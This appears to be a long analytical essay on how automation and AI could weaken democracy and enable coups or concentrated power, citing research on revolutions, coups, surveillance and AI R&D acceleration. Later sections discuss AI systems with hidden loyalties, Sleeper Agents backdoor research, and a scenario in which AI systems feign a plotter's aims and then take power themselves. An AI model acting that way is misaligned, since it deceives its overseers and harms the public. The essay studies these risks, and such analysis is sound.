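Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014). They used revolutions elsewhere in Europe between 1820 and 1938 to measure how much reason each government had to fear one at home. This measure is useful because a government's own reforms don't cause revolutions abroad. They found that countries were more likely to extend the vote after these revolutions. But revolutions spread ideas as well as fear, so a government may have reformed because its people or its own ministers had changed their minds.

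Evidence from Russia fits the theory less well. In 1864 the tsar created local assemblies in which peasants had some of the seats. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger, 2018) found that peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often. This contradicts the simple idea that unrest wins representation, but it fits Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that rulers needn't share power with people who are a constant threat. However, later patterns of redistribution did not fit their claim that representation works as a promise to redistribute.

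Other theories give workers a smaller role. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that democracy came mainly from newly rich groups who feared that the state would take their property, much as Venice's merchants limited the power of the Doge. If they are right, automation wouldn't remove the main force behind representative government, because the owners of AI would still want protection from the state. But Venice's merchants did not share representation with people who owned nothing, and the owners of AI would have little reason to do so either.

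Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), suggest that much of the elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians to provide public services. A politician who needs only a few hundred votes can win them with jobs and favours, but one who needs fifty thousand has to offer something everybody can use, like clean water. Britain's crowded cities badly needed sewers in the nineteenth century, and rich people caught cholera too. This reason for a larger electorate could survive automation as long as rich and poor shared air, water and diseases, but it would be weaker if the rich could buy their own protection.

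### Soldiers and voters

Governments have needed soldiers as well as workers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies grew enormously once railways could carry and supply them. Armies shrank in the late twentieth century, as precise long-range weapons made large numbers of troops less useful. A government that asks millions of men to risk their lives may find it hard to deny them a vote. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women, and the electorate grew from under 8 million to over 21 million.

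But countries with mass armies often didn't give their people equal votes. Prussia had conscription from 1814, yet until 1918 its elections to the state parliament gave richer taxpayers more weight. Women won the vote in New Zealand in 1893 without serving in an army. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, although Switzerland had relied on a citizen army for generations. Military service may have strengthened the case for the vote, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for winning it.

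The decline of mass armies is a better guide to what happens when a government stops needing people. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. It stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Other democracies also ended conscription without taking votes away.

People may still have lost some influence over policy. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that democracies taxed the rich most heavily after mass wars, when it seemed unfair that some citizens gave their lives while others made profits. America's top income tax rate has fallen from 94 percent in 1944 to 37 percent today. Globalisation and changing ideas about economics also lowered taxes, so the end of the draft explains at most part of this fall.

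### Can votes outlast the need for workers?

Democratic rules can survive after the reasons for them have gone, because people plan around elections, parties exist to win them, and officials who ignored a result would risk prison. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. If AI makes rich democracies much richer, this pattern suggests that they may survive.

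Whether wealth will keep protecting democracy depends on why it does so. If people fight less over money when there is plenty of it, more wealth should help. If wealth protects democracy because many people have secure incomes and useful skills, automation could remove that protection even while national income rises. Hungary's democracy also weakened badly after 2010, without a coup, at a higher income than Argentina's in 1975. Its government changed the electoral rules and gained influence over the courts and the press. People could still vote, but it became harder for them to vote the government out.

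Pensioners are the most familiar example of people with influence but no jobs. In the 2020 American presidential election, about 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the state pension helped to make older Americans so active in politics, because it gave them the money and time to take part and a benefit to defend. President George W. Bush tried to partly privatise the system in 2005, just after winning an election, and failed. If Campbell is right, a generous income paid to everyone could also help people stay politically active after losing their jobs.

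But pensioners live in a society that still needs most adults to work. Many own houses and have children who vote with them in mind, and younger workers expect to need a pension themselves. Pensioners' political influence therefore shows that a voter can have influence without a job, but it doesn't show whether elections would still decide anything if hardly anyone worked.

Migrant workers in the Gulf are needed but have little political influence. Foreigners do more than nine out of ten jobs in Qatar, and the economy would stop without them, but they can't vote. An employer can replace any one of them, and the state can deport those who organise a strike. Being needed as a group gives people leverage only if they can act as a group. Citizenship and freedom to organise therefore matter separately from work, so people who lose their jobs have some hope of keeping a voice. It also means people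 could lose political influence before they lose their jobs, if governments got better at breaking up organisations.

### Leverage from disruption

Blackmail is the simplest illustration of the idea that people could keep power through their capacity to do damage. Trammell and Patel give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They note that this is illegal today, but call the illegality a political problem rather than a technological one.

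Unlike a virus, however, a strike becomes more powerful as more people join it, so its force roughly reflects how many people want something. Strikers can also call it off as soon as they get what they want. One person with a virus could be as dangerous as a million people. Threats of that kind would give the most power to whoever was most willing to kill, and governments would have good reason to watch everyone closely.

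Violent resistance also has a poor record. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Nonviolent movements may have chosen easier opponents, so the gap probably overstates the advantage of avoiding violence. Stephan and Chenoweth explain the gap by noting that peaceful campaigns attracted more people, and that soldiers and officials were more willing to change sides when the crowd was large and unarmed. Those campaigns depended on the government's need for human cooperation, which automation might end.

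People without jobs could still block roads, occupy buildings or refuse to pay rent. These actions could harm a government that depended on a few large data centres and power lines, though the government could guard a few sites more easily than a whole country.

Trammell and Patel compare the problem to physical fitness. When most people worked in fields, their work kept them fit, and when they moved to offices, some had to start going to the gym. Similarly, people once got political leverage as a by-product of their jobs, and after full automation they would have to maintain it deliberately. The comparison is helpful but a little too optimistic, because powerful people can gain from weakening others' political leverage but have little to gain from stopping them exercising.

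## Could a few people rule through AI without human cooperation?

A government that ignores its voters still needs people to enforce its decisions. East Germany watched its citizens more closely than almost any other state. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every sixty people in the country. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready to stop them. Nobody gave the order to attack, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The government knew a lot about the marchers, but no official would take responsibility for a massacre, and nobody could be sure that the militia would carry one out.

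AI can already do some of the work that informers do. To rule without human cooperation, a government would also have to replace the officials who pass on orders and the people who carry them out.

### Why a coup needs company

About half of all coup attempts fail. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain which ones fail, using 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Other scholars had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election among officers.

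An officer who hears that tanks are in the capital has to choose a side before he knows who will win. These invented numbers show what he might gain or lose.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | +2 (promotion) | −10 (prison) |
| He stays loyal | −6 (dismissal) | 0 (no change) |

If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, he does better by joining when

2p − 10(1 − p) > −6p,

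which means when p is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. Suppose he also despises the plotters, so that joining them costs him another 2 points whatever happens. He then needs a probability above 67 percent, but he still joins if he is confident enough that they will win. This is why plotters hurry to a radio station to announce that they are in control. Singh says in WNYC Studios' *Breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition* that such claims are usually premature and that their purpose is to create "self-fulfilling expectations".

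The side with more force can therefore lose. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's camp persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they no longer expected their troops to obey. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, recounts the case.

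Generals are better placed than captains to make a coup look already decided. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) examined 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, and other officers in 29 percent.

Orbach accepts much of the theory but thinks Singh gives too little weight to beliefs and to civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, a mutiny by junior officers collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to put it down, because even the rebels considered his word sacred. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a television station, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that one of Singh's Ghanaian cases, from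 1967, ended when loyal officers arrested the plotters. These critics agree with Singh that a coup needs officers, but disagree with him about what makes officers take sides.

Machines built to obey one commander would follow his orders regardless of what other forces did. If they made up enough of an army, a plotter would no longer have to convince anyone that he was winning. He might not need many of them. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and human officers who saw machines holding the capital might decide that the coup had already succeeded. Machines could also make coups bloodier. The Strategy Bridge reports Singh's finding that coups cause few deaths partly because officers don't want to sacrifice their own soldiers, and a commander of robots would have less reason to hold back.

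Automation could also protect existing dictators. Albrecht and colleagues found that coup attempts by officers outside the elite raised a dictatorship's chance of becoming democratic by about 105 percent, while attempts from inside the elite had no significant effect. The outsiders broke up the group in power, whether or not they wanted democracy. A dictator who replaced his majors and colonels with machines would remove one of the ways dictatorships end.

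### When soldiers change sides

Rulers also depend on soldiers to suppress mass protests. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) argue that soldiers and police hesitate to fire on unarmed crowds because they fear the political and personal consequences, and that they can change sides more safely when a movement is peaceful because it is unlikely to kill them when they surrender. Chenoweth and Stephan's later book (2011) found that defections by security forces raised a campaign's chance of success by 60 percent, according to E-International Relations' review, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Levine's summary of the book, also titled *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports a different statistic, that 60 percent of the larger peaceful campaigns achieved such defections.

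Neither figure is very reliable. By Singh's logic, soldiers abandon a government when they expect it to fall, so some defections may result from a campaign's success rather than cause it. Both figures also predate the corrected tables that Chenoweth and Stephan issued for the book in April 2026.

That same month, Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, argued that the book had misreported some results in its own favour and that modest changes to the statistical model altered others. They see no clear basis for claiming that peaceful campaigns work much better than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan replied in August with a working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, and called the evidence "surprisingly strong" in its title. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, had earlier reproduced the book's main results but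 warned that researchers may have overlooked some campaigns. If they missed peaceful movements that the police crushed early, the book's success rate for peaceful campaigns is too high.

The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful campaigns beat violent ones. The argument about AI requires only that governments sometimes fall because their forces won't act, as East Germany's government did. How often this protects people is less certain. About 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have lost, according to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*. Inkstick's *The limits of non violence part I* describes research by political scientists Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts, who found that the advantage of peaceful resistance also disappears when an ethnic minority is resisting. So human enforcers are often obedient enough for a ruler's purposes, and many people already have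 little of the protection that machines would remove.

### What AI has done for rulers so far

Researchers have observed AI helping police and officials control people, but not replacing those police and officials on any large scale. The best-known study is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined records of nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020. In the quarter after unrest in their area, local governments bought more facial recognition and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs.

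It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the places that buy it are the ones that expect unrest. So Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to a smaller increase in unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. This is fairly good evidence of suppression, but it is indirect, as they acknowledge. Areas with more cameras may also have had better-organised police, and the reports of unrest come from news media, which miss many protests in a censored country.

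In the two years after winning a government contract, the companies also produced about 49 percent more software than before, including products for ordinary customers. An autocratic government can thus strengthen its AI industry by buying technology that helps keep it in power.

Better information can also change how a government treats people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, compares Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county introduced one, its government spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a ruler has to keep everyone fairly content only if he can't identify his opponents and arrest them. Surveillance could therefore weaken the fear that led Oman's sultan to build clinics, long before machines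 replace any workers.

Russia has used facial recognition more directly. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases in 2023 and found that cameras had helped the police arrest hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the police began stopping people in the Moscow metro before they could reach a protest.

### The same tools in democracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, expected such systems to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies. They compared six, following each from the first idea to its present use:

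- Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- Slimme Check, a Dutch system for screening welfare applications
- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police database in the Chinese region of Xinjiang
- Sfera, the facial recognition system in Moscow's metro

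The research found many of the same features in systems under democratic and autocratic governments. Officials reused administrative data for policing, rules had gaps, and staff ignored procedures that were supposed to give a human the final say. Central control by a security agency could put a system beyond outside review, but when a system was spread over many agencies and companies, each participant could blame another.

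Flock's network, for example, lets thousands of American police forces search one another's cameras. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, reported that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Local purchases had made a national system for tracking protesters possible, though no central authority had ordered one.

Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation in English, and their six cases can't show how common the problem is or whether any of these countries has become less free as a result. The Dutch case is also rather encouraging, because the people affected could object, as Xinjiang's residents could not. Amsterdam tested Slimme Check on real applications, found that it was biased, and dropped it in 2023 after objections from welfare recipients and others.

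In all these cases, people still made the arrests. A camera can find a protester in a crowd of thousands, but a police officer has to take her to a cell, a prosecutor has to charge her and a judge has to convict her.

### How AI could reduce the number of people needed

The rest of this argument is a projection. Forethought's three risk factors all reduce the number of people who would have to agree to an illegitimate seizure of power. Suppose a plan needs twenty people, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing or informing the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the plan needs only three people, the chance is about 73 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a plan that needs fewer people is less likely to fail.

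| | Open loyalty to a leader | Hidden loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true technically | AI and robots can do the work of soldiers, police or officials | A hidden aim survives testing and further training | AI far exceeds human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design or cyber attack |
| What must be true institutionally | The state deploys them under one person's control | Few people can see how a developer trains its models, and the state buys the result | A few people can use the AI without supervision |
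| Who could use it | Heads of state and military commanders, or company heads inside their own firms | Mainly company heads | Company heads and senior officials |
| What would block it | Courts, legislators and divided command | Independent audits, several suppliers and staff who notice | Wider access, records of use and strong competitors |

An openly loyal AI workforce is the easiest danger to anticipate, because a legislature can ask whom an army's robots obey and refuse to fund them if it dislikes the answer. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since the public and the courts will press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate claim to their obedience. It is harder to settle whom the machines should obey when lawful authorities disagree, for example when two candidates both claim to have won an election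 and each orders the army to protect him. Engineers would have to decide in advance what the machines should do, and a government at war might deploy them before anyone had a good answer.

The price of robots may not be an obstacle for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1. Running 10,000 of them around the clock would cost about $1.6 billion a year at the higher price and less than $90 million at the lower one. For now, the much bigger obstacle is that no humanoid robot can do a soldier's job.

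An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its owner while favouring someone else. Forethought considers company executives the most likely people to arrange this, because they control the training, though a senior employee, an official or a foreign government might also try. Today it would be very hard to do without many engineers finding out. That protection would disappear if AI systems did the engineers' work, and a compromised system might then help to build its successors.

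Some experiments have tested whether auditors could catch a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to behave badly only under certain conditions, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In a later exercise, they gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Auditors' access therefore seems to matter a lot, but these were fairly simple models with objectives that researchers had chosen for a test. Forethought worries that the company with the strongest AI might be the only one able to check its own products, though it does not claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding it.

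A small group with exclusive access to AI systems could use them to plan its moves, or to gain military or political advantages that others couldn't match, even if the army never adopted AI. An executive could claim unrestricted use because it makes him more productive, and a president could cite national security. Developers have already limited access to some new models for safety reasons. Restricting a dangerous model to keep it from criminals can also leave it in the hands of a few executives.

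### Power without a coup

A leader could also use AI to weaken checks on his power while keeping the courts and elections. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they have too few staff. A tax office that can examine one return in a hundred might, with AI, examine all of them and then prosecute only the opposition's donors. Each case could be legally sound, although the choice of targets would be corrupt.

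Officials now limit abuses of power by delaying orders, leaking information or refusing to comply. Forethought worries most about AI replacing officials in bodies meant to restrain the government, such as electoral commissions. This would require much less capable AI than a robot army would. It is also closer to the evidence from China and the United States, where AI has added to what existing agencies can do. A leader who tried it would still need many people to cooperate, at least at first, and could lose an election before replacing them.

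### Do slow armies and human commanders prevent this?

Armies tend to be cautious about weapons that might fail or kill their own soldiers. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an attack near Kharkiv that used only ground robots and drones. The machines replaced soldiers at the front, but people controlled them remotely, so the commander still needed a crew.

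Forethought answers that competition will push armies to automate, because an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. This is plausible in a war between strong powers, but it gives little indication of how fast armies will automate. The American directive also doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets.

Human command alone is a weak safeguard against a coup, because the person in command may be the one planning it. Requiring more people to agree gives a country more protection. If one general can direct ten thousand drones, a human is in command, but nobody else has a chance to refuse. A second person's approval can also become a formality. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by Lavender, an AI system, before approving a strike. The army disputed this account and said that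 analysts had to verify each target independently.

Machines also need people to repair them and to supply chips and electricity. A coup may last only a few days, so a strike by technicians might come too late to stop it. But a government that stayed in power for years would depend on these workers until machines could do their jobs. A plotter could therefore seize power without human soldiers well before machines could replace the workers he would need to keep it.

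### What if everyone has AI?

Rivals, journalists and citizens will have AI as well. They could use it to find weaknesses in a government's systems before an attacker does, or to notice that the tax office is investigating only one political party. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had similar capabilities. The disagreement is about how large the gap in capabilities will be. Open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months, which is reassuring unless a lead of that length comes to matter much more than it does now.

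Even if everyone can use the same AI software, a government can have more force than its citizens. A citizen with an excellent AI adviser still has no drones, and the government can cut off the adviser if it runs in a data centre. AI therefore helps ordinary people more with finding things out and organising than with resisting soldiers.

AI could either help or hinder the coordination that coups depend on. Turkey's coup plotters failed partly because they couldn't silence every channel. Convincing fake videos might make it impossible for officers to know which generals had joined, and many would probably wait, which usually helps the government in office. But if a whole army relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell every officer that all the others had already chosen a side. The adviser would then serve the same purpose as the radio station in the coups Singh studied, with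 more authority and no competing broadcast. Having several independent advisers would make this much harder.

### Could the machines refuse?

Developers can train AI to refuse unlawful orders. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude under which the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The document compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. A model that reliably behaved this way might be a better safeguard than human soldiers, since it would have no career or family to protect.

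Copies of one model tend to make the same decision, though, so they may all refuse an illegal order or all comply. Soldiers would react in different ways, and a few refusals can encourage more. Whoever controls the training can also test the model's response in private and retrain it, whereas a general can't rehearse a coup with his soldiers without revealing the plan. A model's tendency to refuse therefore protects the public only if the plotter can't remove it. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models but not every specialised one, and nothing obliges a government that trains its own AI to include a rule requiring refusal.

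Human refusals also depend on recognising a coup, and a soldier in the streets of the capital can see whom he is facing. But a single small task given to an AI model may contain no sign of its purpose, and much of what a plotter would ask for, such as legal research or a search for software flaws, looks like ordinary work. Forethought therefore recommends reviewing patterns of use over time as well as training models to refuse.

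### The ruler's own doubts

A plotter has to rely on systems he probably doesn't understand. The weapons might malfunction, and a head of state who buys them from a private company can't easily rule out that they secretly obey the company's chief executive. The Defense Department has raised a similar fear about Claude. As hidden loyalties become more sophisticated, buyers will be less able to trust their own armies, which could deter a cautious leader who is comfortable in office.

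Rulers have long had the same problem with human bodyguards. Many dictators keep several security forces that watch one another, so that no commander can act against the dictator alone. A ruler could copy this by buying AI systems from several developers, but he would again depend on people, because each developer's executives and engineers might inform on him or refuse to cooperate.

A leader who expects to go to prison when he leaves office may take the risk anyway. He could also misjudge the AI systems in a way that no human ally could exploit. Forethought describes a scenario in which AI systems that only appear to share the plotter's aims help him carry out a successful coup, then take power for themselves once they no longer need him.

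## When does concentrated AI capability become a catastrophic risk?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, but it didn't use its lead to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army was large, and spies had already sent details of the design to Moscow. Sole possession of the most capable AI could also pass without disaster. That depends on how large the lead is, how long it lasts, what the AI can do outside a data centre, how much outsiders know, and whether anyone can take the power away.

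Disasters also differ in whether people can recover from them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but can never regain real influence over the future. The paper calls for separate evidence at each step towards such an outcome, because explaining how a disaster starts doesn't explain why nobody could stop it or recover from it. A coup followed by ten years of dictatorship would be terrible, but it wouldn't be permanent disempowerment if people later regained control of their government.

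### How a constant delay becomes a growing gap

A developer can stay exactly four months behind the leader and still fall further behind. Suppose we count capability as effective AI labour, the number of skilled people it would take to do what a developer's AI systems can do. If this number doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader has

2^(L/D)

times as much labour as the follower.

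| Labour doubles every | Four-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | × 1.3 | × 2 |
| 4 months | × 2 | × 8 |
| 2 months | × 4 | × 64 |
| 1 month | × 16 | × 4,096 |

In the bottom row, the follower still reaches each level four months after the leader, but by then the leader's level is 16 times as high.

Having sixteen times the labour doesn't give a leader sixteen times the power. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam looked at experiments with many AI agents working in parallel and found that extra agents get through more problems, but that the gains on hard problems often shrink very quickly. A leader that only has more copies of the follower's model will therefore mostly work faster. A better model is more dangerous because it may break into computer systems that the follower's model can't defend, however many copies the follower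 runs.

Courts, voters and parliaments don't speed up along with the leader. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Slow institutions can also slow the leader down if its plans depend on building permits, customers or the cooperation of officials.

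### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Doubling times would shorten if AI helped researchers to build better AI, which would then help them even more. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, looked for signs of this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Anthropic showed it scores for unreleased models and data on how it trains them, and METR interviewed about 15 members of staff. The report came out on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

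METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it guesses that AI accounts for most of the speed-up. If a doubled pace means effective labour doubles every two months instead of every four, a developer with a four-month lead now has four times as much effective labour as its rival, rather than twice as much.

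Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index it used may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff put the productivity gain from Anthropic's best internal model at up to twelvefold. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

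AI can speed up research without starting an acceleration that sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more researchers or compute. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On its rough figures, 1 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient, which raises the index by 0.065 points. If each additional point adds 15 percent to research effort, then 0.065 points add about 1 percent, so each improvement leads to another of the same size. Progress accelerates by itself if a point adds more than 15 percent, and the effect fades if it adds less.

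Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point, compounded, which they think is very likely too high. It is based on a fourfold gain in productivity reported by Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in October does not show that the threshold was reached, because it came from newer models with more points, and researchers' own work is only one of the things research requires. The figure per point has probably been rising, though, so a past average may understate its current value.

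Naam thinks the feedback is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models could finish 80 percent of tasks without help only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. Scores on public tests suggested that one of these models should manage tasks of about four hours. According to Naam's later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an economic objection from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas,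 that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, while OpenAI's records come from everyday research, where it is often unclear what a good result would look like. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow fields with quick, reliable checks, such as software and mathematics. This is only partly reassuring, because although governing a country lacks such checks, it is easy to tell whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

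The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, but nobody has shown that it can sustain itself. Even a temporary acceleration could matter if it happened at one company first. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to doubt confident predictions that it will soon stop.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether a similar feedback could operate in a whole economy. If AI and robots did the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, so its growth would speed up as its economy got bigger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

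His model uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose that a bloc of countries starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world with 40 percent, and that k is 0.001 (these numbers are only for illustration). The bloc then grows by 6 percent a year at first and the rest by 4 percent.

| Years | Output of the bloc | Output of the rest | Share of the bloc |
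|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The rest of the world reaches every level of output about eight years after the bloc, so the delay is constant here too. If both had kept growing at the same steady rate, the bloc's share would have stayed at 60 percent. The formula gives infinite output in the seventeenth year, so real growth would have to slow before then.

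To outgrow the rest of the world by cutting off trade, a leader needs more than half of world output. Otherwise, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster as a group. The United States has about a quarter, but Davidson thinks it could reach about 70 percent if AI raised its position as much as the industrial revolution raised Britain's. America and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But an economy that doubled every year could recover quickly, and the leader could also reduce trade gradually.

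Davidson's main doubt is whether a leader could prevent copying. OpenAI's o1 model became much easier for rivals to imitate after OpenAI published a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing power. Companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. If American AI is best used to direct German workers in German factories, the new robots will be in Germany. An American government that wanted to outgrow Germany would have to ban its own companies from selling AI there, and voters might object to becoming poorer to dominate an ally.

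He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. A group that had taken power in a coup might make that effort, or America and its allies might make it against authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc would have some reason to hesitate, because a majority of them could later block the minority's access to technology in the same way.

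A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying would become much harder once AI did the research. No human employee would know the secrets, so none could sell them or take them to a competitor, and a head start of months might then be enough. This is a good point about leaks by employees, but rivals could still learn by using a product or taking a robot apart.

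Secrecy could also slow the leader down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and finds that sharing improvements can make progress across the field self-amplifying, even when no organisation could achieve this alone. In such a field, a developer that stopped exchanging ideas might lose some of the improvements that had sped up its own work.

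### From software to the physical world

The scientists at Los Alamos designed the atomic bomb, but they accounted for only about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. About 80 percent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, according to figures from the historian Alex Wellerstein in News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*. Similarly, a developer with the best AI would have the design expertise but would still need industrial facilities to produce what it designed.

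Davidson calculated how fast a single company would have to grow to own more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up, it would have to double its capital every month, because nine doublings would give it $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company might first use automated research to develop much stronger AI, but he still calls the scenario unlikely.

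It is easier to destroy things than to build or run them. An attacker can shut down power stations that a new government would have to keep working. A cyber attack uses computers that other people have built, and a virus reproduces by itself. A group with a lead in software could therefore cause a disaster long before it could sustain a government. But designing a new weapon may require slow experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up experimental fields less than mathematics or computing.

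### What outsiders know about the leader

A government can't respond to a lead it hasn't noticed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and hadn't released them when METR's report appeared. Comparisons of released models, such as the one that puts open-weight models four months behind, leave out unreleased ones and may understate the lead.

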